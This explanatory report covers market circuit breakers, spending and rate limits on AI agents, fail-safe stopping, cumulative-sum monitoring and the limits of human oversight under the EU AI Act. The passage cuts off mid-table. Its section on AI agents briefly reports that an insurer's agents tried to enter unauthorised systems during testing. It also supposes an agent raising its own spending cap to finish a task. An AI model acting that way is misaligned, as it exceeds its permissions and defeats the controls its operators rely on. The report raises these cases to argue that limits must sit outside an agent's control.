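After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced breakers for individual shares and later replaced them with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. Under the LULD Plan, which regulators approved as a pilot in 2012 and made permanent in 2019, nobody may trade a share outside a band around its recent price:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

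The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for shares in the main indices that cost more than $3, and 10% for most other shares above that price.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If a wave of selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel every offer at that price. If they do, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause for another five. If the price instead slips to $24.40 and stays there for five minutes, the average has moved by more than 1%, which is enough for an update, and the new band runs from $23.18 to $25.62.

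The plan thus combines a price limit with a trading halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a simulation with artificial traders, found price limits and halts about equally effective at preventing falls when they had the same settings. Halts did better only when mistaken orders in individual shares caused the fall. With a price limit alone, unfilled sell orders piled up around the lowest permitted price.

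### Market-wide halts

A second breaker stops trading in all American shares and share options when the S&P 500 index falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% before 3.25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how exchanges reached these numbers by trial and error. They first set the thresholds in points on the Dow Jones index, and in 1988 a fall of 250 points meant a 12% loss. Share prices then rose for years, and the thresholds drifted out of line with the market. By October 1997, even a raised threshold of 350 points was a loss of only about 4.5%, and the breaker stopped a market that was still working. When trading resumed, prices fell further and a second threshold closed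 the market early. The exchanges then switched to percentages and chose 10%, 20% and 30%, but the 9% fall in the Flash Crash did not reach the first of them. They adopted the present levels in 2012.

### Checks inside the trading firm

Price bands and halts act on orders that have already reached an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to check orders before they get there. A broker's software must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks mistaken because of its price or size or because it repeats earlier orders. The broker must control these checks itself and cannot leave them to the customer.

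European Union rules that have applied since 2018 require similar checks, including a limit on how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches that limit, the software disables it until a staff member switches it back on. The rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange they use.

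A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm may still own billions of dollars of shares it never wanted. It may also increase the firm's risk by cancelling orders that would have reduced it. If a person has to press the switch, they must first recognise the emergency, which took too long at Knight, whereas the limit on repetition takes effect without anyone recognising the problem.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

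On 24 August 2015, American share prices plunged when trading opened. According to the SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7.8% by 9.35 a.m. and had recovered past its opening price five minutes later. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts in individual securities that day. Of these, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products, mainly funds whose shares trade like a company's. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

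The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the index it relied on was out of date. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and by 9.35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. Nobody can be sure a halt would have helped, but traders did not get the protection the rule appeared to offer.

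The rule for restarting trading also caused problems. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, let a halted fund reopen only within a narrow price range. Trading in one fund paused 11 times. SEC staff concluded that the price restriction slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays, according to FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

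The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three funds that track the same index. Trading in two of them never paused, and the gap between their buying and selling prices widened to about six times its usual size. Trading in the third paused twice, and between the pauses its gap exceeded 250 times the average. The same shortage of buyers could have caused both the pauses and the gap, so the comparison does not show that the pauses widened it. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity were good predictors of which funds paused.

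The exchanges then proposed changes to the reopening process (Federal Register, 2017). By March 2020, NYSE Arca and one other exchange postponed a reopening if orders indicated a price outside a set range, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds with this protection were less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker had its first real test under the current rules during the COVID-19 panic, when it triggered four times in eight trading days.

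| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Index at its lowest that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% |

The trading halts worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading each time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But CME, the futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

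It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, without causing harm, because price quotes fluctuated less once trading resumed. But the group was made up of exchanges and large trading firms, and a chaotic opening often settles without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes across groups or periods to separate an event's effect from other trends. It found that prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive just after the market reopened, but that investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The study concluded that the halts helped on balance.

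### China's four days

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. The first halt on 7 January began at 9.42 a.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), and trading was due to resume at 9.57. By 9.58 the index had fallen by 7%, and the market closed for the day, according to HKEX's second *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016).

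The Chinese regulator suspended its circuit breaker rule that evening. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together, faults that had already appeared in New York in 1997.

### The magnet effect

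Many critics blamed the Chinese closures on the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before an expected halt and so make the halt more likely.

Suppose a trader has to raise cash today to repay a loan. Selling at once in a volatile market means accepting £1,000 less. Waiting costs nothing unless the market closes for the day, when the missed repayment would cost £5,000. The trader does better to sell at once if the chance of closure is above 20%. Each such sale pushes the index down and raises that chance for the next trader. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost the trader £500, waiting would always be better. By this reasoning, the rush to sell should be strongest near a threshold that closes the market for the day, especially if an earlier halt has just made it clear to traders that the threshold is close, and China's design had both features.

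Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result with a formal model of investors who trade to share risk. In the model, prices become much more volatile and trading surges as the market nears the trigger, so the breaker makes the market more likely to reach it. They report that market data support these predictions. Other models favour halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that breakers look better when a model includes traders with unequal information, because some of them can then learn something during a pause.

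The evidence from China conflicts, which is not surprising with only two days of halts to study. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that hit their individual daily price ceilings during the market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger, but the study covered only a small group of shares. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds, where the loan example suggests it should have been strongest.

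The American halts of 2020 also provide little clear evidence on whether traders rush to trade before a halt. Research by the WFE, the trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT centre thought that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, but a steep fall can speed up for many reasons. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, too soon for anyone to react to it. 18 March was the only day when traders had hours to watch the index approach the threshold.

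The MWCB Working Group argued that the 7% and 13% thresholds probably weren't pulling the index toward them, because it kept falling after each halt but never reached 13%. This is weak evidence about the 7% threshold, because the magnet effect concerns the rush before a halt, not where prices end up. The group sensibly drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day and has never been reached under these rules.

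### Limits on AI agents

Firms that use AI agents already apply limits much like those inside trading firms.

| Limit on an agent | Measured quantity | Action | Restart | Nearest equivalent in trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Money spent in a period | Block further payments | A new period starts or a manager raises the cap | Credit or capital limit |
| Rate limit | Actions per minute or hour | Delay or reject further actions | Automatic, as time passes | Cap on messages sent to an exchange |
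| Restricted permissions | None; the software checks the type of action | Refuse every time | An administrator grants access | Ban on trading certain securities |

Unlike a reviewer, a spending cap limits the loss even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. However, an agent with a £2,000 daily cap that resets at midnight can spend £4,000 in two hours if it goes wrong at 11 p.m. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this. If a firm runs 50 such agents on the same model and an update makes them all misbehave, it could lose £100,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its cap. The firm therefore also needs a limit on total spending, as it does with the FSB's approval thresholds for single payments.

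Limits must also run outside the agent's control, just as traders cannot edit the exchange's price bands. During testing, some of the insurer's agents tried to enter unauthorised systems. An agent that could reach the settings page might similarly raise its own cap to finish a task.

Other features of market circuit breakers are harder to apply to agents. An exchange can stop everyone who trades there, but no equivalent body can pause all the agents that different firms use. No agreed index measures how badly agents are behaving. A halted share order waits or lapses, but a halted agent may leave a job half done. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's old insurance and reaches its cap before buying the new policy, the customer is left uninsured. The designer therefore has to decide whether an agent at its limit should finish the step, undo the last one or hand over to a person.

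### When stopping is dangerous

The safety of an automatic limit depends on the action it triggers. When a driverless car encounters a situation its software cannot handle, it usually slows down and stops. In San Francisco in 2023, driverless cars repeatedly stopped in traffic, and the city's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which they blocked or interfered with its crews. Stopping may have been safe for the passengers, but it was unsafe for anyone waiting for an ambulance held up behind the car.

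After a crash, a driverless car can do more harm by pulling over than by staying where it is. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over, its standard response, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

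Many cars can also stop at once for the same reason. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stood still at junctions. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Requesting confirmation was a sensible rule for a single car, much as Facebook's rule for its address servers was for a single disconnected site.

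A five-minute pause in trading a share harms few people, so an exchange can stop trading first and investigate later. A driverless car on a busy road or a network that carries emergency calls needs a safe, reduced mode of operation instead, which the operator has to design and test beforehand. For the car, this might mean moving slowly to the kerb only after checking that nobody is underneath or beside it.

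### Slow change under a fast threshold

All the market breakers described here respond to sudden change, so a slow fall can fail to trigger them. Suppose the $25 share loses 0.5% every five minutes. Its reference price falls with it, so the share never comes near the edge of its band, yet by the end of the six-and-a-half-hour trading day it costs about $17. The market-wide breaker would halt trading after a similar slide in the index because it measures the fall from the previous day's close. But that baseline resets each morning, so the index could fall 6% a day for a week and lose 27% without triggering a halt.

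That is reasonable for prices, because a company may really be worth a third less by evening, and investors need to know. It is a bad model for a lender's wrongful refusals or a platform's harmful recommendations, where the operator needs a limit on the total change since a fixed point.

Factories have long used one method, the cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 decisions a day and its system's normal error rate is 1.0%, or 100 errors. Each day it updates a running total, S:

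S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + today's errors − 105)

The extra five errors allow for chance variation. Keeping S from going below zero prevents a good month from offsetting a later bad one. If the error rate rises to 1.1%, S grows by about five a day, and an alarm set at 50 will sound after about ten days. An alarm that sounds only when a single day has more than 130 errors would take about five weeks on average to catch the same rise. Each alarm would sound falsely about once every two years.

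The method depends on a fixed baseline. Suppose the operator updates its software every week, each update adds 0.02 percentage points to the error rate, and the operator treats each new version as the new normal. After 20 weeks the error rate has reached 1.4%, probably without setting off an alarm, because the baseline has moved as a share's reference price does. An alarm that compared errors with the original 100 would probably sound by about the fifth week. Someone other than the team that writes the updates should therefore decide when to reset the baseline.

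Most firms cannot check 10,000 decisions a day, and a lender cannot count its wrongful refusals because it doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the "selective labels" problem). It could still track a substitute, such as the refusal rate for applicants with short credit histories, though a rise in that rate might be justified.

When an alarm signals slow harm, the operator rarely needs to shut the system down immediately, because one more day adds little damage and an abrupt stop could cause more. The operator can instead freeze updates, send more cases to staff or go back to an earlier version while looking for the cause. Going back helps only if the operator has kept the earlier version and it still suits current customers.

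## Human oversight

An operator that responds to an alarm by sending more cases to staff relies on them to notice the software's errors. Legislators in many countries treat such human oversight as a standard safeguard, but experiments suggest that people often do it badly.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides the work of human oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help the overseer remain aware of automation bias,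 the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the system's user, such as a bank or police force. The user must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article specifies how many cases one person may review, how long a review should take or what share of errors reviewers must catch.

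Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. If each checker independently caught 60% of false matches, 40% would get past one checker but only 16% would get past both. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the same resemblance may mislead both people, and a checker who knows that a colleague has already approved a match may look less carefully.

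EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Police and border agencies are the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most.

None of these duties applies yet. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, both articles are among the high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

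### Four jobs with one name

People use "oversight" for at least four jobs, which need different skills.

A loan officer who approves single decisions needs the facts of each case and time to consider them. An engineer who watches a stream of automatic network changes intervenes only in exceptional cases, and has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. An auditor who samples last month's decisions is too late to prevent them, but can find patterns that a reviewer of single files would miss. A board or public authority that decides whether to use the system needs to know how well it performs overall, and what would happen without it.

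The loan officer is "in the loop" and the engineer is "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly describes human judgement at the design stage, during live monitoring and after a decision.

An organisation that does one of these jobs well can still fail at another. A loan officer might check and agree with every refusal, yet miss that the lender had misjudged everyone with a short credit history.

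Most rules on human oversight concern individual decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement, a term also used in the debate about autonomous weapons. The seven did not define "meaningful", and none of the 41 required agencies to test beforehand whether their staff could oversee the algorithms.

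### What early research found

Doubts about human oversight predate current autonomous systems. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause the operator's skills to deteriorate. She also argued that operators are given an impossible task when they are asked to check a machine that was installed because it outperforms them.

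Psychologists later distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts make these errors too, and that training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output do not eliminate them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the research as showing that people pay less attention to a channel once a machine is handling it. Article 14's aim of keeping overseers aware of automation bias is therefore sensible but unlikely to be enough.

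People also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice. Many American courts give judges a computer-generated estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live face recognition too much, judging matches to be correct at about three times the true rate. Willingness to disagree with software therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good, because reviewers may disagree in the wrong cases.

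### Recent experiments

How much automation bias researchers find depends partly on whom they test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers who earned more by working fast and had no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. These results are more reassuring for a hospital or bank with experienced reviewers than for a company that pays contractors by the case.

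The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In many office systems, rejecting a suggestion also takes extra work, because the reviewer has to fill in a form instead of clicking once to approve.

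*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment that European Commission researchers ran with professionals. The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work and decided how much borrowed money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. A "generic" model used the applicant's gender and nationality among other facts, while a "fair" model left those two out.

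They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. One group decided alone, another received advice from the fair model, and a third from the generic one. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

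Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory advice to the same limited extent. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The advice still changed the overall result. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

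Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion (reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. An overseer can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate is a poor sign of safety. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well people catch ordinary errors, because the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 92% against 85% in the banking task), which gave participants a financial reason to follow discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

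Newer studies also show that estimates of automation bias depend heavily on how it is measured. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often people agree with the AI. But a reviewer who agrees with a good system 95% of the time may simply be right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, discusses a stricter measure that counts cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. An employer could use the same measure, but only if its reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's advice.

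### How much a review team can catch

Limited time can undermine human review. Suppose a bank's fraud system raises 2,000 alerts a day and 5% of them, or 100, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors miss 40. If haste cuts their detection rate to 30%, they miss 70. Ten reviewers who each spend 400 minutes a day on alerts have two minutes per alert, or one minute if the bank halves the team or the number of alerts doubles.

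Reviewers also reject some correct alerts. Suppose they do this with 2% of the 1,900 correct alerts, or 38 a day.

| Review | Wrong alerts let through | Correct alerts rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Hasty | 70 | 38 | 108 |

Hasty review leaves the bank with more mistakes than no review at all. In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

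d × e > f × (1 − e)

Here e is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct outputs they wrongly reject. With an error rate of 5%, careful reviewers help if they reject fewer than 3.2% of the correct alerts. For hasty reviewers, the limit is 1.6%. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank might accept more missed frauds to avoid freezing an innocent customer's account. It would need to know d and f to make that choice, but many organisations do not measure either.

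### Why review weakens as systems improve

If the bank's supplier improved the system until only 0.1% of alerts were wrong, a reviewer who handles 200 alerts a day would see about one error a week instead of ten a day. The whole team could then prevent at most two mistakes a day, while rejecting 2% of the correct alerts would add 40. If reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, they would have to reject fewer than one in about 1,700 correct alerts to prevent more mistakes than they added.

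Reviewers are also likely to get worse at checking alerts. After hundreds of correct alerts, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. As Bainbridge warned, staff who rarely decide a case alone lose practice. The few errors that remain may also be the hardest to recognise.

People who supervise autonomous systems can stop paying attention. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. Morris, Maddalon and Miner report in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* that the operator had spent 36% of the drive watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. They also faulted Uber for having no system to keep its operators from becoming complacent.

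Morris and colleagues at NASA suggest that the Uber car's record of driving well led its operator to shift the risk onto it, much as an insured driver may take less care. They call their paper speculative, and nobody can establish her reasoning from one crash. But Uber's safety plan required a person to spend hours watching a car that usually drove well and still be ready to react within seconds, which few people can do reliably.

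Weaker review does not always lead to more harm. In the bank example, two unnoticed errors a day are still far fewer than the 40 that careful reviewers used to miss. But if drift or a bad update later pushes the error rate back up to 5%, reviewers who have stopped looking would miss more errors than the careful reviewers did.

### Remedies for weak review

An organisation can measure vigilance by planting test cases, the method suggested earlier for people who approve payments by AI agents. If the bank slips 20 wrong alerts a month into each reviewer's queue, someone who catches 60% of errors should find about 12, and someone who catches 30% about six. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would see only about four real errors in the same month, and the bank might never learn which alerts they were. The bank also needs to plant correct alerts, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly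 by rejecting everything. The tests also make errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. Their main weakness is that they cover only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can wait two minutes without thinking about the alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* also notes that studies disagree about how time pressure affects automation bias. The rule is more useful for limiting how many alerts an employer can assign to each reviewer. At two minutes each, 2,000 alerts take nearly 67 hours to review, so a bank with five reviewers would have to hire more, generate fewer alerts or acknowledge that half go unreviewed.

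Legislators often rely on explanations to help reviewers see why a system reached its result. In the evidence Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the software worked. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and repeated practice. The parole experiment reached a more hopeful conclusion about explanations that deal specifically with fairness. But in the Commission's experiment, professionals could see on screen how gender had affected each applicant's grade. The generic model still shifted their choices against women, which suggests that explanations help only people who have a reason to act on them.

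Stronger evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of advice after first committing to a preliminary answer. This takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task, so a bank might require it for a random tenth of cases. The bank could also use those cases to measure how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement after seeing the machine's.

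Reviewers need the authority to refuse a system's recommendation, but American judges had that authority and often used it badly. Employers can also weaken it. A loan officer who must justify every rejection to a manager, but no approvals, will learn to approve. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's consent for any override, which might deter careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree with the system. A refusal also has to take effect, which the cancellation of a gun alert at Kenwood High School did not.

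Rotating staff limits boredom and can preserve skills if people move between checking the software and handling cases without it. Moving them from one screen of alerts to another would do little for their skills. A drawback in network control is that a new supervisor must learn what has happened in the past few hours before they can judge whether something is wrong. The support for rotation comes more from research on attention and practice than from direct tests, so an employer should use planted cases to check whether detection improves.

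None of these remedies is certain to last. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions when the state introduced a risk tool, but then drifted back towards their earlier habits. A test in the first month after launch may therefore be a poor guide to results in the second year.

### Who should prove that review works

Defenders of human review can point to cases where it succeeds. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. The Parliament Magazine mentions similar successes in Britain, and drivers who took over from their self-driving cars in time. Review also has purposes besides accuracy. Laws and official policies often have goals that conflict, and someone has to decide how they apply to a person whose circumstances nobody foresaw. People also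 tend to find it dehumanising when a machine alone evaluates them.

This argument is most convincing when the reviewer knows something that the software does not. The card company employee who took Allen's call could hear that he was driving to California, whereas the fraud filter had only his purchases. The professionals in the Commission's experiment likewise thought they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation. A reviewer who sees only the software's data and score has far less to add.

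Green argues that a promise of human review makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from those who chose it to the staff who operate it, though he does not want software to decide alone. He gives the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to consult a score that is not allowed to affect sentences, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

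Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, a public agency would have to explain in writing why the use is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency or developer would test how people and the software perform together in a laboratory, first with members of the public because that is quick and cheap, then with the staff who would do the job. A public body would review the report and could refuse permission. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep tracking when staff override the algorithm, for example to check for racial disparities.

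Green would base the amount of human involvement on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it should be left mainly to the algorithm, since too much human intervention could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

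A small town cannot easily afford two rounds of experiments before buying a program. Towns that use the same product could share the results, although local working practices affect how staff respond to it. Reviewers may also perform better in a laboratory test than they would at work, because they know that someone is watching and have no backlog. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest warnings avoided this problem because it took place during real emergency calls.

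A regulator could require the evidence from private firms, which have no city council to approve their systems. The article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to make tests of human oversight mandatory. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively but does not prescribe a test, so much will depend on what proof regulators accept when the duty takes effect. A reasonable minimum would be the two numbers from the bank example: the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn.

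## Audits, monitoring and incident reporting

A regulator can judge whether reviewers catch a system's errors only if someone has kept records of those errors. Organisations can make records in an impact assessment before they use a system, through monitoring while it runs, and in an incident report after it does harm. An audit is an independent check of those records or of the system itself.

### Impact assessment before use

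An impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system could harm, how, and what its operator will do about it. The AI Act requires one from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, lenders that score individuals' creditworthiness, and firms that price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, which groups this will affect, what risks they face, how people will oversee the system, and how those affected can complain. It then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

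The duty starts in December 2027. It does not cover critical infrastructure, so a telecoms operator does not have to assess its network controller in this way. The European Commission is preparing guidance that includes a template for these assessments, according to a list on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange documents. A template makes assessments easier to compare, but an author can complete it without giving any evidence that the safeguards work.

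Engineers' assurance cases are stricter. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a case divides one main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, a lender might claim that its model is safe to use because it predicts well for people with short credit histories, staff catch most of its errors, and next year's applicants will resemble those in the test data. A critic can challenge each of these claims separately. The claim about next year's applicants is a prediction, so the lender would have to keep checking it.

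Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often consult them before approving a system. Porter and colleagues want to extend safety cases to ethics, so that using a system is acceptable only if nobody affected could reasonably object. They illustrate this with a hypothetical robot taxi service, but this example does not test whether the method would improve real decisions.

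### The quality of assessments and public registers

Evidence on existing assessments is patchy and not very encouraging. Isola found that TikTok's risk assessment contained little about the repeated exposure that worried regulators. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. Only three met all its basic requirements, and the police's crime forecasting system was not one of them. Unlike most outsiders, the auditors had legal powers to obtain the records.

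New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide for itself that its software falls outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell which employers were right to do so, which is a serious weakness in the rule.

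Public registers, in which agencies list the algorithms they use, have a similar problem. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but in early 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only a few dozen records. The EU's database of high-risk systems will keep police, migration and border entries in a section closed to the public. In its July 2026 amendment, the EU also cut the information that providers must enter when they claim that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a journalist who wanted to challenge it would have less information.

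### Monitoring in operation

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release, and to correct any problems. Much of that data belongs to the bank or police force that uses the system. Article 72 exempts from this requirement the police's sensitive operational data, which may include the patrol records a provider would need to detect a feedback loop.

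Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. In principle this covers correlated behaviour, although a provider can rarely inspect its competitors' software.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation, which authorities can inspect. The original text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* reproduces, required a binding template by February 2026. The European Union has replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. However, authorities will find it harder to compare two lenders that track different things.

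According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, recommends turning data from the system into a set of indicators, logging them, setting automatic alerts and testing accuracy regularly, partly because training data become outdated. The choice of indicator matters because an alert on Optus's national total of emergency calls, for example, would probably have missed the failed calls.

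### How a cumulative-sum chart finds a slow rise

The cumulative-sum chart can catch a slow rise in errors in monthly audits as well as in daily checks. Suppose a payment company's auditors check 10,000 fraud decisions a month and normally find 100 errors. An ordinary alarm would sound if they found more than 130 in one month. For the chart, they subtract 105 from each month's error count and add the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. They investigate when the total passes 50.

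| Month | Errors | Errors minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 113 | +8 | 8 |
| 4 | 109 | +4 | 12 |
| 5 | 118 | +13 | 25 |
| 6 | 102 | −3 | 22 |
| 7 | 121 | +16 | 38 |
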